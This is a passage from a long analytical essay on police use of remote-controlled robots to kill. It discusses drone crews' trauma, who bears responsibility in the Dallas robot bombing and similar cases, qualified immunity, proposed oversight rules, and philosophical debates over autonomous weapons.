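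### What drone crews do when told to fire

Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown both fighters and drones, interviewed 111 American drone pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed. The sensor operator runs the camera and guides the missile. Of those interviewed, 94% reported an emotional, social or mental reaction to their first kill. All of them rejected the comparison with a video game, and 84% said they felt mentally engaged in combat despite the distance.

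Twenty-two people, more than a third of those Campo asked, had delayed or declined a strike because something "did not feel right." All of them believed that they had saved civilians by doing so. Separately, about 4% of the crew members had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of these had tried to hide it from their commanders.

Other writers also reject the idea that remote operators are indifferent. In *RPA Ethics*, Ward argues that drone pilots feel surprisingly close to people they watch for days. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews, treats as a myth the idea that distance makes killing emotionally easy. French crews were a special case, though, because they flew from bases in the region where they were fighting.

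Campo's interviews are good evidence that operators are not indifferent to killing, but they offer little evidence about whether distance makes killing somewhat easier. He had no comparison group of fighter pilots, who might refuse more or less often. His subjects were volunteers talking to a fellow officer, with an obvious reason to say they took killing seriously. He also could not interview people who had left because of severe trauma, although an Air Force psychologist estimated there had been fewer than ten in four years.

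Drone operators suffer post-traumatic stress at the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, according to the political scientists Huntington and Eckert, who offer this as a reply to the idea that, in theory, drones should let crews strike "without remorse." It is a good reply about remorse but a weaker one about willingness to kill, because a person may find it easy to press a button and then sleep badly for months.

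### How many operators fall ill

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition in which a person keeps reliving a horrifying event in memories or nightmares, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. The Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues surveyed 1,084 American drone operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014) and found that 4.3% had symptoms that fit the diagnosis. In a later survey of 715 operators, the figure was 6.15%, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, cites a study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within two years.

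Police figures are older and come from smaller groups. In 1989, the Dutch psychiatrist Berthold Gersons reported on 37 Amsterdam officers who had been in serious shootings. Seventeen had PTSD at some point afterward, and only three had no symptoms.

| Group | How researchers counted | Share with PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force drone operators | medical records | under 1% |
| US Air Force drone operators | survey of 1,084 | 4.3% |
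| US Air Force drone crew who had seen a traumatic event live | survey of 715 | 6.15% |
| US Army drone operators | new cases within two years | 8.2% |
| US troops back from deployment | range across studies | 10–18% |
| Amsterdam police after serious shootings | 37 officers | 46% |

The epidemiologists Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared all 709 drone pilots who served in the Air Force between 2003 and 2011 with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013). After adjustment, the two groups had similar rates of 12 mental health outcomes, and both did better than people in other Air Force jobs.

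Drone crews get PTSD less often than soldiers returning from deployment, and about as often as other pilots. Xue and colleagues write that the rate among drone operators is comparable to that of combat troops and sometimes higher, but the figures they cite don't support this. Their review needs careful reading elsewhere too, since its table lists social isolation as protecting operators.

### Why the figures differ

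The biggest reason the estimates differ is how researchers count cases. The first two rows of the table describe the same kind of people, but the survey found more than four times as many cases as the medical records. A pilot who tells a doctor about nightmares may lose permission to fly, while answering a survey carries no such risk. Otto and Webber relied on diagnoses, so pilots of both kinds may have been hiding their symptoms equally well.

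Air forces choose pilots partly for their mental health. In *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025*, pilots and aircrew had the lowest rates of diagnosed mental health disorders of any occupation in the American forces. Drone pilots who are as healthy as other pilots are therefore unusually healthy, and police operators may not be. According to *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), the survey that found 6.15% included only crew who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. This probably explains some of the difference from 4.3%.

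The definition of PTSD may lower the reported rates among drone operators. Xue and colleagues say that operators often fail to qualify for the diagnosis because nobody threatens their lives. This has been less of a problem since 2013, when the American psychiatric manual began to count repeated exposure to traumatic events through a screen if it is part of someone's job.

Long hours affect operators' mental health separately from any killing. Drone crews often work 12-hour shifts for weeks. In Chappelle's surveys, operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to have symptoms. Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat* reports that the same was true of those who had done the job for 25 months or more. The New York Times reported in 2011 that 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots in an Air Force survey had high levels of stress, which they blamed mostly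 on long hours and changing shifts. An air force could reduce some of this strain by hiring more people.

Researchers disagree about the effect of watching a target for a long time. Otto, quoted in Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, explains drone pilots' distress by saying that they may stare at the same ground for days and then "witness the carnage," while other pilots leave quickly. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes crews who must keep watching the target after the strike and see people carry away bleeding survivors or gather bodies into blankets. The Intercept (2021) quotes a crew member who watched a man play soccer with his son, helped kill the man far from home, and then saw the family mourn in high definition.

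Campo found no appreciable difference in reactions between crew who had tracked a target for a long time and those who had not. The strongest reactions came after missions where friendly troops were in danger, or where a strike hit or nearly hit civilians. Chappelle's later survey also linked symptoms to the number of events in which bystanders died. Crew seem to suffer more from deaths that should not have happened than from knowing the person they killed.

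That survey is also relevant to the idea that sharing a decision reduces guilt. Operators who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death were more likely to have symptoms. The survey does not show whether sole responsibility would have been worse, but sharing it did not prevent symptoms.

Besides PTSD, operators can suffer what psychologists call moral injury, meaning the guilt, shame or loss of trust that follows when people do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their own values. In *Drones Risk and Moral Injury*, Enemark argues that operators are at risk of it precisely when they are morally engaged. Moral injury is not an official diagnosis, so there is no reliable estimate of how common it is. Xue and colleagues report that crews who fire missiles feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch. Early evidence suggests more burnout too, though rates of diagnosed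 PTSD may be about the same.

Not every group of operators does badly. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports that 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes, had average questionnaire scores for depression and anxiety well below the level that suggests illness. The US Congress has ordered a new study of PTSD, moral injury and burnout in remote crews, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

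### One killing in a career

A police operator would probably kill at most one person in her life, and most of the strains on drone crews would not apply to her. She would not spend years on 12-hour shifts, watch a village every day, or go from a strike to her child's soccer game several times a month. She would also have less opportunity to grow used to killing. The British Psychological Society describes experiments by Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff in which people who thought they were killing bugs killed more as they went on. It is far from clear that killing people works the same way, but if it does, police operators are less likely than drone crews to become hardened.

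But a police operator who kills only once is still killing for the first time, and almost all of the drone crew members Campo studied reacted to their first killing. Those who felt unprepared were more likely to react badly, as were those who had never flown crewed aircraft or deployed to a war. A police robot operator may be a bomb technician who trained to save people from explosives. In Dallas, the team had less than an hour to get used to the idea of killing with a robot.

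A police standoff resembles drone crews' most distressing missions more than their ordinary ones. Danger to friendly troops produced some of the strongest reactions in Campo's interviews, and a police operator's colleagues are usually within range of the suspect. The operator is also close enough to hear the blast, may have heard the suspect talking for hours, and will have to explain the killing to investigators.

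For these reasons, officers who have shot someone may be a better guide than drone pilots. Klinger, the criminologist who studied SWAT teams, interviewed 80 officers about 113 shootings. Nearly half had trouble sleeping in the first day, and about one in ten still did after three months. Most recovered, although he interviewed only officers willing to talk about their shootings.

Officers in shootings have often nearly died, and a robot would spare them that. Irina Komarovskaya and colleagues (2011) studied 400 American officers, nearly 10% of whom had killed or seriously injured someone in their first three years of service. Those officers had more PTSD symptoms even after the researchers adjusted for threats to the officers' own lives, though the link was fairly weak. Sending a robot would therefore probably reduce the psychological harm to the officer who kills, but not remove it.

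### Should killing be easier to live with?

On one view, a lighter psychological burden on the operator is simply good. If police have to kill a man, the officer's suffering does him no good, and a city that sends an officer to kill owes her protection from psychological as well as physical harm. Jenkins was probably right that remote killing harms operators less than combat harms the people sent in person, since drone pilots have lower rates of PTSD and don't die in combat.

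Wayne Phelps, a former Marine Corps officer whose book is discussed in The Intercept, suggests ways to make remote killing psychologically easier. Crews could keep more social distance from their targets and refer to them in technical language. Commanders could also divide the work so that the person who watches the target closely is not the person who kills him.

However, killing remotely may not lighten the operator's burden. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people who direct groups of drones in emergencies, criticizes the idea that commanders have a duty to use remote systems in part to shield operators from guilt. Physical distance does not reliably create moral distance. Citing Enemark, the paper suggests that remote operators may even lack a justification available to soldiers in danger, who can feel that the danger gives them permission to kill. An officer who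 kills to save her own life can tell herself that she had no choice, but an operator can say this only if someone else was in danger.

A deeper objection is that reluctance and remorse restrain killing, so no one should try to eliminate them. The best evidence for this is the 22 drone crew members who held back. They delayed because something bothered them, and if they were right, the delay saved lives. An operator trained to see only a target might not notice that a suspect has put down his rifle and is crying.

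However, a reluctant operator who hesitates while a gunman counts down may let a hostage die. The strength of a person's reluctance also doesn't show how wrong the killing would be. Greene points out that if someone asked for advice about the trolley problem, nobody would answer that it depends on whether you have to push the person. Remorse comes too late to restrain the killing that caused it. It could restrain a later one, but most police operators will never face that decision again, and nobody has shown that drone crews who suffer more afterward kill more carefully.

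The two views conflict less once the period before a killing is separated from the period after it. Before the killing, the operator's doubts may carry information about whether the man is still dangerous, so police should be wary of anything that removes them. After it, her suffering helps nobody. Campo's results suggest that commanders can relieve it without numbing anyone in advance. Crew in squadrons that did not usually socialize after missions were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after their first strike. (Colleagues can do harm here as well, if they celebrate a killing and teach a newcomer to stop minding.)

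Dividing the work is the hardest of Phelps's suggestions to judge, because police already do it. In Dallas, Gordon talked to Johnson while Borchardt prepared to kill him. This spares a negotiator from killing a man who has come to trust him, and it lets someone keep talking until the last moment. But the person at the detonator may know least about whether the man is about to give up. A department can keep the benefits if it requires the operator to hear from the negotiator just before firing and lets her refuse without hurting her career. Half of the drone crew members who opted out of killing did so in secret, so their commanders never learned what had troubled them.

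## Who answers for a killing by remote control

It is harder to say who should answer for a remote killing when several people each do part of it. In Dallas, one officer kept Micah Johnson talking, another proposed the bomb and drove the robot, the chief approved the plan, and a teammate set off the bomb. The city and the company that made the robot were also involved, less directly.

A person can answer for a killing in several ways. He may deserve moral blame even if he broke no law. A criminal court can imprison him, a civil court can make him pay damages, and his department can demote or fire him.

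Sharing the work of a killing does not reduce anyone's guilt. If two people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, each faces a full sentence. Texas law makes a person who intentionally helps with a crime guilty of it too, so members of a police team who knowingly killed a man after he surrendered would all be guilty. Blame is harder to assign when everyone acts in good faith on someone else's mistaken report, because each of them may then have a good excuse for killing a man who threatened nobody.

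### The people in the chain

The negotiator usually knows the most about the suspect but doesn't decide whether to kill him. Larry Gordon, the Dallas negotiator, told Police1 that the bomb was the right call, and he helped carry out the plan. The robot hummed as it moved, and Brown, the police chief, later said Gordon's talk had distracted Johnson from it, according to the Dallas Observer (2018). Someone who knowingly distracts a man while a bomb approaches shares moral responsibility for the killing, whether or not it is justified. A negotiator would deserve legal blame mainly if he withheld a sign that the suspect was about to surrender or misreported what the suspect had said.

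Police do use robots to deliver phones, and the lie about the phone in Dallas may also lead the next cornered man who has heard about it to refuse to let a robot near him.

Brown had the clearest responsibility, because the robot could not go in without his approval. He accepted it publicly, but he relied on his officers' reports about the scene and left the details to them. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) quotes him as saying that he asked how much explosive they were using and told them, "Don't bring the building down." He said that was the extent of his guidance. A commander who gives so little guidance is still responsible for the risks he could have asked about. Under federal civil rights law, a supervisor can be liable for force he personally approved, though not just for being in charge.

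The people who build the bomb decide how strong it is. According to Thompson, the SWAT sergeant told his officers to ask an explosives expert how much explosive to use and how far to pull back, so the expert may have influenced that decision too. If the blast had killed a student two rooms away, investigators would have wanted to know how the officers had calculated the charge. Builders who follow careful advice that turns out to be wrong are less to blame than builders who guess.

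The operator is the last person who can stop the killing, and he should refuse a plainly unlawful order. But American law lets him rely heavily on his colleagues. In *White v. Pauly* (2017), an officer arrived late at a confrontation and fatally shot an armed man without warning him. The Supreme Court ruled that no settled principle required the officer to second-guess what his colleagues had already done. An operator who takes the controls hours into a standoff is in a similar position.

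Borchardt, who drove the robot in Dallas, and the teammate whose detonator worked are about equally responsible for Johnson's death, because both meant to kill him and acted on the same information.

A city is responsible for the rules and training that come with its equipment. Dallas had no formal plan for using the robot this way, according to Motherboard, and that may have helped the city legally. A person suing a city over a constitutional violation must usually show that its policy or custom caused the harm, or that an official with final authority over policy made the decision. In a 2016 case about a street vendor, a federal appeals court said that the final policymaker in Dallas was the city council. Johnson's family would have had trouble holding the city liable for a plan that officers made up in 20 minutes and a chief approved. A city with a written policy on robot bombs might be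 easier to sue, which gives cities a reason not to write one.

The manufacturer had the least to do with the killing. Bomb-disposal robots were not designed for use against people (Fortune, 2016). Isaacs and colleagues would treat a robot that carries out a harmful order as the officer's agent, which would make the officer liable. They think a manufacturer might share liability if harmful uses became a pattern and it still hadn't added a lock to prevent them. Since Dallas, makers of these robots can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen this use. But a lock would be hard to design, because technicians have legitimate reasons to put small charges on the robots.

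### What happened after Dallas

The Dallas police spent a year investigating the attack and the killing. They went through more than 500 video files and talked to more than 240 people, according to the Dallas Observer, then gave the case to the district attorney in July 2017. On January 31, 2018, a grand jury declined to charge anyone. The district attorney then returned all the evidence to the police.

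This process had two weaknesses. The department was investigating a plan that Brown, its own chief, had approved, although he retired a few months into the investigation. A grand jury meets in secret, mostly hears what prosecutors choose to present, and gives no reasons. Its decision not to indict the officers therefore doesn't show whether the jurors thought Johnson was about to shoot, or whether they thought the police could have waited.

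There seems to have been no lawsuit over Johnson's death. Texas generally gives people two years to bring one, so the time ran out in July 2018. The public record was still thin by then:

- On July 11, 2016, the journalist Jacob Silverman asked for the robot's video. Silverman (2016), in *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*, shows that he received incident reports but no video.
- On July 19, 2016, the city asked the Texas attorney general for permission to withhold records from at least 17 requesters. Courthouse News reports that the city said some of the material was "highly intimate or embarrassing" and that some could endanger undercover officers. Motherboard, one of the requesters, says police admitted having video from the robot and from body cameras.
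- After the grand jury's decision, D Magazine noted that police still would not say whether they would release the remaining details.
- In October 2018, WFAA asked for the whole file. The attorney general sided with the station, but the police released little for more than a year. Thousands of photos and dozens of hours of body-camera and dashboard video came out only in 2021, after the station complained.

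Most of the video therefore came out about three years too late for a lawsuit. Johnson's relatives could have sued without it and asked a judge to order its release, but judges often dismiss such suits early if the family can't describe in detail what the officers did wrong.

### Qualified immunity and a new kind of force

A person whose constitutional rights an officer violates can sue the officer for money. Qualified immunity, a rule created by the Supreme Court, ends many of these suits before trial. The officer wins unless the judge finds that the officer violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. The rule does not protect officers from prosecution or being fired, and cities can't use it when they are sued.

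In practice, "clearly established" often means that an earlier court has ruled on nearly the same facts. Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but the judges decided that the facts were too different, and the man lost.

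Officers who kill with a robot can point to many new facts when they claim immunity, such as the distance, the camera and the bomb, but they would not always win. The Supreme Court has accepted that in an obvious case the general rule from *Tennessee v. Garner* is enough to defeat immunity. If police blew up a man who had thrown his rifle down the hall and raised his hands, a judge should see that they had no right to kill him by any method. Officers would have a better chance of immunity if the man still had his rifle but had been quiet and contained for three hours.

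Since 2009, judges have been allowed to decide whether earlier cases clearly forbade what the police did without deciding whether the Constitution forbids it. A judge can therefore rule against a family because no earlier case clearly forbade using a robot bomb on a contained man, and leave the constitutional question open. The next family would then lose for the same reason. A bystander's family might do even worse, because many courts hold that police have not "seized" someone they hit by accident. That family would usually have to show that the officers' conduct "shocks the conscience," a much harder test.

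A robot bomb used after Dallas did lead to a lawsuit. In June 2018, Maine State Police surrounded Michael Grendell, who was in a mental health crisis, at his house in Dixmont. After 20 hours, they used a robot to set off a bomb, meaning to knock down a wall so they could see him, but the house collapsed, according to the Bangor Daily News (2019). Grendell survived and came out, and officers shot him in the face and torso. The head of the state police said Grendell had kept walking toward them with a firearm.

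Grendell sued 18 members of the state police and one member of the attorney general's office. He alleged that police used too much explosive and set it off when a team with members trained for mental health crises was less than 15 minutes away. The Bangor Daily News (2022) reports that he settled in November 2020 for $400,000, the most Maine law allowed, and would have kept about $250,000 after legal costs. His lawyers had sought $120 million. Such caps generally apply to claims under state law, not to federal civil rights claims, which qualified immunity can defeat. Because the case never went to trial, it set no precedent on whether police may use a robot bomb this way.

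### Better evidence, weaker judgment

Supporters of robots can argue that a remote killing is unusually easy to investigate. The robot's camera can record what the operator saw, and the controls can log when he fired. A commander usually gives the order in advance, and everybody knows who that was. After an ordinary gunfight, in contrast, investigators may need laboratory tests to learn whose bullet killed the suspect. (In Dallas, 11 officers fired guns at Johnson, and two used the explosive.)

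Remote operators also can't claim that they panicked and fired to save themselves. In 2015 a London officer known as W80 killed Jermaine Baker during a planned operation to stop a gang from freeing a prisoner. According to the Metropolitan Police, a public inquiry found that the officer "honestly believed that Mr Baker posed a lethal threat" and that he had to shoot to defend himself. Prosecutors did not charge him, and a panel dismissed the misconduct case in October 2025. An operator in another room would have had to show that Baker was threatening someone else.

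In Dallas, the police had video from the robot but did not share it. A recording helps only if someone outside the department can see it. It also shows only the end of the process. If a commander orders a killing because he believes the suspect has just shot a hostage, the video may show the killing clearly but not who told him about the hostage or how sure that person was.

The other objection is that people may judge less carefully when each does only part of the work. Common Dreams reported in 2014 that Heyns, the UN expert, had warned that the "decreased personal involvement" of officers makes it unclear who is responsible if things go wrong. The commander may assume the officers on the scene have checked the facts, and the operator may assume the commander knows something the operator doesn't.

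### The killing of Jean Charles de Menezes

On July 22, 2005, London police killed Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, after both kinds of assumption proved wrong. Suicide bombers had killed 52 people in the city two weeks earlier, and on July 21 four more bombs had failed to go off properly. Police traced a suspect, Hussain Osman, to an apartment on Scotia Road. De Menezes lived in the same building and used the same front door. The European Court of Human Rights' *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016) describes the case.

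The plan was to follow people who left the building and stop them when it was safe. A surveillance team would watch the door, and specialist firearms officers would make any arrest. Commander Cressida Dick was in charge from a control room. At a briefing, the firearms officers learned that an order for a "critical shot," meant to kill at once, would come directly from her, but that they could take such a shot without her order if they challenged a suspect and he did not comply.

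When de Menezes left for work at 9:33 a.m., the firearms officers had not arrived. Surveillance officers followed him onto a bus. They first called him "a good possible likeness" to Osman, then a few minutes later "not identical," and they kept logging him as unidentified. But the control room staff seem to have believed that the surveillance officers had identified him. The leader of the firearms team remembered hearing over the radio that it was "definitely our man."

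As de Menezes reached Stockwell underground station, Dick ordered the surveillance officers to stop him, then changed her mind because the firearms team had arrived. By then he was inside. The firearms officers ran down the escalators and onto his train. Officers pushed him into a seat, and two of them shot him repeatedly in the head.

The police watchdog mostly criticized how officers had passed on information. The Independent Police Complaints Commission's *Stockwell 1* (2007) found that two surveillance officers believed the man police shot was not the suspect, and that nobody told Commander Cressida Dick. She had ordered her officers to "stop" him, an unclear instruction for people expecting a suicide bomber. The radios did not work underground, so she couldn't have called the officers back. Police had not recorded the briefings or the talk in the control room.

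The shooters wrote their statements together the next afternoon, after learning that he had no connection with the bombings. They described a bulky jacket, but cameras had filmed him in a thin denim one. Someone appears to have altered the surveillance log so that an entry identifying him as the suspect instead ruled him out. The head of the force also delayed the watchdog's investigation for several days.

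Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to charge any officer. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police, as an organization, of breaking health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. The jury said Dick bore no personal blame, and she later became head of the force. De Menezes's cousin complained to the European Court of Human Rights that no individual had been prosecuted, but the court ruled by 13 to four that the British investigation had been adequate.

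The shooters could say that they trusted the control room, and Dick could say that nobody had told her about the doubts. The surveillance officers had never said they were certain and had not fired. *Is there a justifiable shoot-to-kill policy?*, a philosophical paper prompted partly by this case, examines the moral consequences of moving the decision from the armed officer to the commander. It concludes that the rules British police then had for suspected suicide bombers made officers unjustifiably likely to shoot an innocent person.

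Police at a standoff will rarely misidentify the suspect, but they might wrongly believe that he has shot a hostage or refused a final offer. A robot's operator, unlike the firearms officers at Stockwell, could safely take a minute to check, but would need to know which facts were in doubt.

### Rules that would close the gaps

The most useful rule would require a named commander to authorize the killing in writing or on a recorded line. Isaacs and colleagues propose locking the weapon until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that the use meets the department's guidelines. The authorization should also state the threat, who reported it, how certain they are and what alternatives police have considered. Under such a rule, someone would have had to tell Dick how unsure the surveillance officers were.

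The operator should still use his own judgment after a commander gives authorization. British police already partly separate authorizing armed force from deciding to shoot. According to IOPC (2021), a report by the police watchdog, a senior commander formally authorizes the use of firearms officers in planned operations. That is different from ordering a particular shot. For a robot, the commander could be responsible for the plan, and the operator for checking that the reasons still hold when he fires. If a hostage might die at any moment, the commander could approve the shot in advance on a condition, for example that the hostage-taker points his gun at her again.

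Police should record the briefings, the radio traffic and the control room as well as the robot's video, and an outside body should keep copies. Officers should write their statements separately, as the British watchdog recommended. Since 2019, California has generally required police to release recordings of shootings and other serious uses of force within 45 days, though they can usually delay for up to a year if release would interfere with an investigation. Under a similar rule, most of the Dallas video would have come out by the summer of 2017, a year before the deadline to sue. Police can reasonably keep some tactics and undercover officers' names secret, but that seldom justifies withholding a whole video.

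Independent reviewers should look at the planning as well as the killing. In Maine, the attorney general's office decides whether a police shooting was justified, but it would also have defended the state police against Grendell's lawsuit. As of March 2024, it had never ruled against an officer over deadly force, according to the Bangor Daily News (2024). Maine also has a panel that examines the incident after the attorney general has reported. The Maine Deadly Force Review Panel's *Deadly Force Review Panel Report on Dexter, June 13, 2024* defines its job as finding out whether police followed accepted and best practices. A panel like that could have asked the Dallas police why officers arrived without gas masks and whether they could have moved back. In the Baker case, W80 was never convicted or disciplined, but the inquiry's *Report into the death of Jermaine Baker* (2022) describes a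 "catalogue of failings" in how police prepared the operation.

The Policing Project suggests limiting immunity when police use armed robots. The Supreme Court justifies qualified immunity by saying that officials need some room for reasonable mistakes. That is a good reason to protect an officer who has a second to decide, but a weaker one when a team has spent hours planning. States don't have to wait for Congress to act. Since 2020, Colorado has let people sue police officers in state court under the state constitution, and qualified immunity is not a defense to those suits. A state would also need to raise any cap on damages as low as Maine's.

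Isaacs and colleagues also propose a fund modeled on the American program for people injured by vaccines. Robot makers and police departments would pay into it, and victims could claim compensation without having to overcome qualified immunity. The fund would help a neighbor whose house collapses, but it would be a poor substitute for a trial after an unlawful killing, because it could pay the family without anyone deciding who was to blame.

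Any limit on immunity should cover every killing that police had time to plan, whether they use a robot or a rifle. If police could be sued only for killings by robot, a chief might send an officer with a rifle into a room where a robot would have been safer for everyone.

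## Robots that decide to kill without a human operator

When police kill by remote control, a person watching a screen decides to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon leaves that decision to software.

Even strong supporters of remote weapons often object to robots that decide on their own to kill. Bradley Strawser and Ryan Jenkins both defend drones, but they joined Duncan Purves in arguing against autonomous weapons, according to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a philosophy paper that rejects their argument. Strawser wants a responsible human being behind every killing. The three argue that nobody can write moral reasoning down as a set of rules, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. The second objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

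### From remote control to full autonomy

Software can gradually take over the shooting. Suppose a robot with a rifle has stopped at the end of a corridor, facing a man holding a hostage.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | finds the man on the screen, aims and fires | carries out her commands |
| Assisted aiming | chooses the man and holds down the trigger | keeps the rifle on him and fires when the aim is good |
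| Approval | accepts or rejects each proposed shot | picks out the man and asks for permission |
| Veto | watches, and can stop the shot | picks out the man and fires unless she objects |
| Full autonomy | switches the robot on | finds the man, selects him and fires |

A robot that waits only for a veto is already an autonomous weapon, because it will kill if the person does nothing.

Approval can also become a formality. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had little time to question it. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. A police operator who approves a proposed shot within two seconds, knowing only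 what the software shows her, would provide about as little protection against a software error as those soldiers did.

### Why operators might hand over control

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who has written about the "warrior code," expected armies to let robots decide to kill. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he describes asking the manager of a US Army project, which the press called a robot army, whether its machines would do so. The manager quickly said that a person would approve every use of lethal force. Sparrow thought this would hold only for a while, because the army's reasons for wanting robots were also reasons to let them choose targets. As battles speed up, having a person approve each shot slows the robot down. The Army canceled the project in 2009, but the pressure Sparrow described is real, and speed is not its only source.

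A robot that loses its signal has to stop, turn back or carry on alone. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after jamming cuts the link. A force can also fly far more drones if one person can supervise several than if each drone needs its own operator.

These pressures are weaker in a standoff. Police can run a cable to the robot, and few gunmen have jammers. A robot that stops when it loses contact usually does no harm, because police can wait. Dozens of officers may surround one man, so there is no shortage of operators. Staffing would matter more if a city wanted armed drones on patrol. In a standoff, the only strong reason to let software decide to fire is speed, when a hostage may die before an operator can react.

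### Arkin's machine without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. He argued that they don't have to be perfect, only better than soldiers at following the laws of war. He pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians.

Arkin argued that a machine might do better because it has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, and because it feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It might also be less likely to ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects. His example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew reported that the plane was descending toward them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing.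 Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into armed robots, software that would block any shot that broke the rules.

This is a better argument for replacing an officer in the doorway than for replacing a remote operator, who has no need to protect herself either. An autonomous robot would be free of her other feelings, such as anger at a man who has just killed her colleagues, and possibly of the expectations that misled the crews in the Kabul drone strike. But software can make similar mistakes, because it learns from examples and can go wrong when a case doesn't resemble them.

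Police could get some of the benefit Arkin describes without letting a machine decide to kill. They could put his governor on a remote-operated robot, where it could block the operator's shot but never fire by itself. Suppose that when the person is harmless, the operator would wrongly shoot in 10% of cases and the software would wrongly allow the shot in 10%. If their mistakes were independent, both would go wrong in only 1% of cases. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because both rely on the same camera. The software could also block necessary shots. If the operator and the software each wrongly held back 5% of the time when a shot was needed, about 10% of necessary shots would not happen, and a hostage might die as a result.

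### Is the risk fair to the people who bear it?

Arkin's argument depends on counting lives, and many philosophers think a lower death toll is not enough to justify autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller defend these weapons in war without relying on the death toll alone. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
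|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Protect everyone equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger a minority | 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people, 1 in 19 million for the rest | 11 |
| Protect some more than others | 1 in 1 million for 10 million people, none for the rest | 10 |

Endangering a minority saves more lives than protecting everyone equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the sake of others. Lenman argues that whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it, and nobody could justify that policy to those million people. The last policy is different because it makes everyone safer than before, though some are safer than others.

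Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like that last policy. One army's soldiers would face no risk, and civilians on the other side would face less than they do now. They say the machines must put civilians at less risk than a human army would, and at as little risk as technology allows. They also want governments to test and license the weapons, as they do with medicines.

These conditions are harder for police to meet. A remote-operated robot already removes the risk to the officer it replaces, so her safety can't justify autonomy. An autonomous robot has to be safer for hostages, neighbors and harmless suspects than the same robot with an operator. And if a human approver would prevent some wrongful killings, the second condition requires one.

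Showing that a machine is safe enough would also take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that it shoots the wrong person in fewer than 1% of cases, testers would need about 300 realistic trials without an error. American police have killed by robot once in ten years, so nearly all the trials would have to be simulations. A software fault would also be in every copy of the robot, so it could endanger more people than one badly trained officer.

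### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons because it is unclear who would be responsible for their killings. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so because it has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, not because of an error. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

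- The designers built the machine to learn from experience and act in ways they could not predict, so he thinks it would be unfair to blame them for what it did.
- The commander sent it into battle but neither ordered this killing nor could have foreseen it.
- The machine can't be a target of punishment unless it can suffer. If it could suffer and take responsibility, its life would matter too, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would save nothing.

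If no one can fairly be held responsible when a robot decides to kill, there is a responsibility gap. Sparrow believes that armies owe even their enemies someone who answers for each death, because otherwise they treat those enemies "like vermin." He also believes that relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill and why. He therefore concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons that make this decision themselves.

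Simpson and Müller reply that a killer's limited responsibility does not excuse whoever armed him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. The children were not fully responsible for the killings they carried out, but Kony was. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is likewise to blame if the learner crashes.

The reply is convincing in the case of a police chief who sends in a machine knowing that it might shoot a man who is surrendering. American law has dealt with a crude version of this case. In 1970 a Californian named Don Ceballos rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage, and it shot a 16-year-old boy in the face. Although no one was there to choose the target, the courts held Ceballos responsible, and in 1974 the state's highest court upheld his conviction for assault. Sparrow could answer that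 a learning machine, unlike a trap gun, is unpredictable. But a chief who can't predict what an armed machine will do has a good reason not to send it, and is to blame if he does.

Simpson and Müller admit that a smaller gap in responsibility remains. Engineers build a bridge to withstand any flood likely within a given period, and if a worse one sweeps it away, nobody may be to blame for the deaths. Regulators might likewise approve a robot that wrongly kills in one of every thousand cases. If the maker met the standard and police used the robot as instructed, a wrongful death might be nobody's fault, though the maker or the city could still owe the family money. A police chief could promise in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robot did, but it would be unfair to punish a chief who had taken every proper step to prevent the death.

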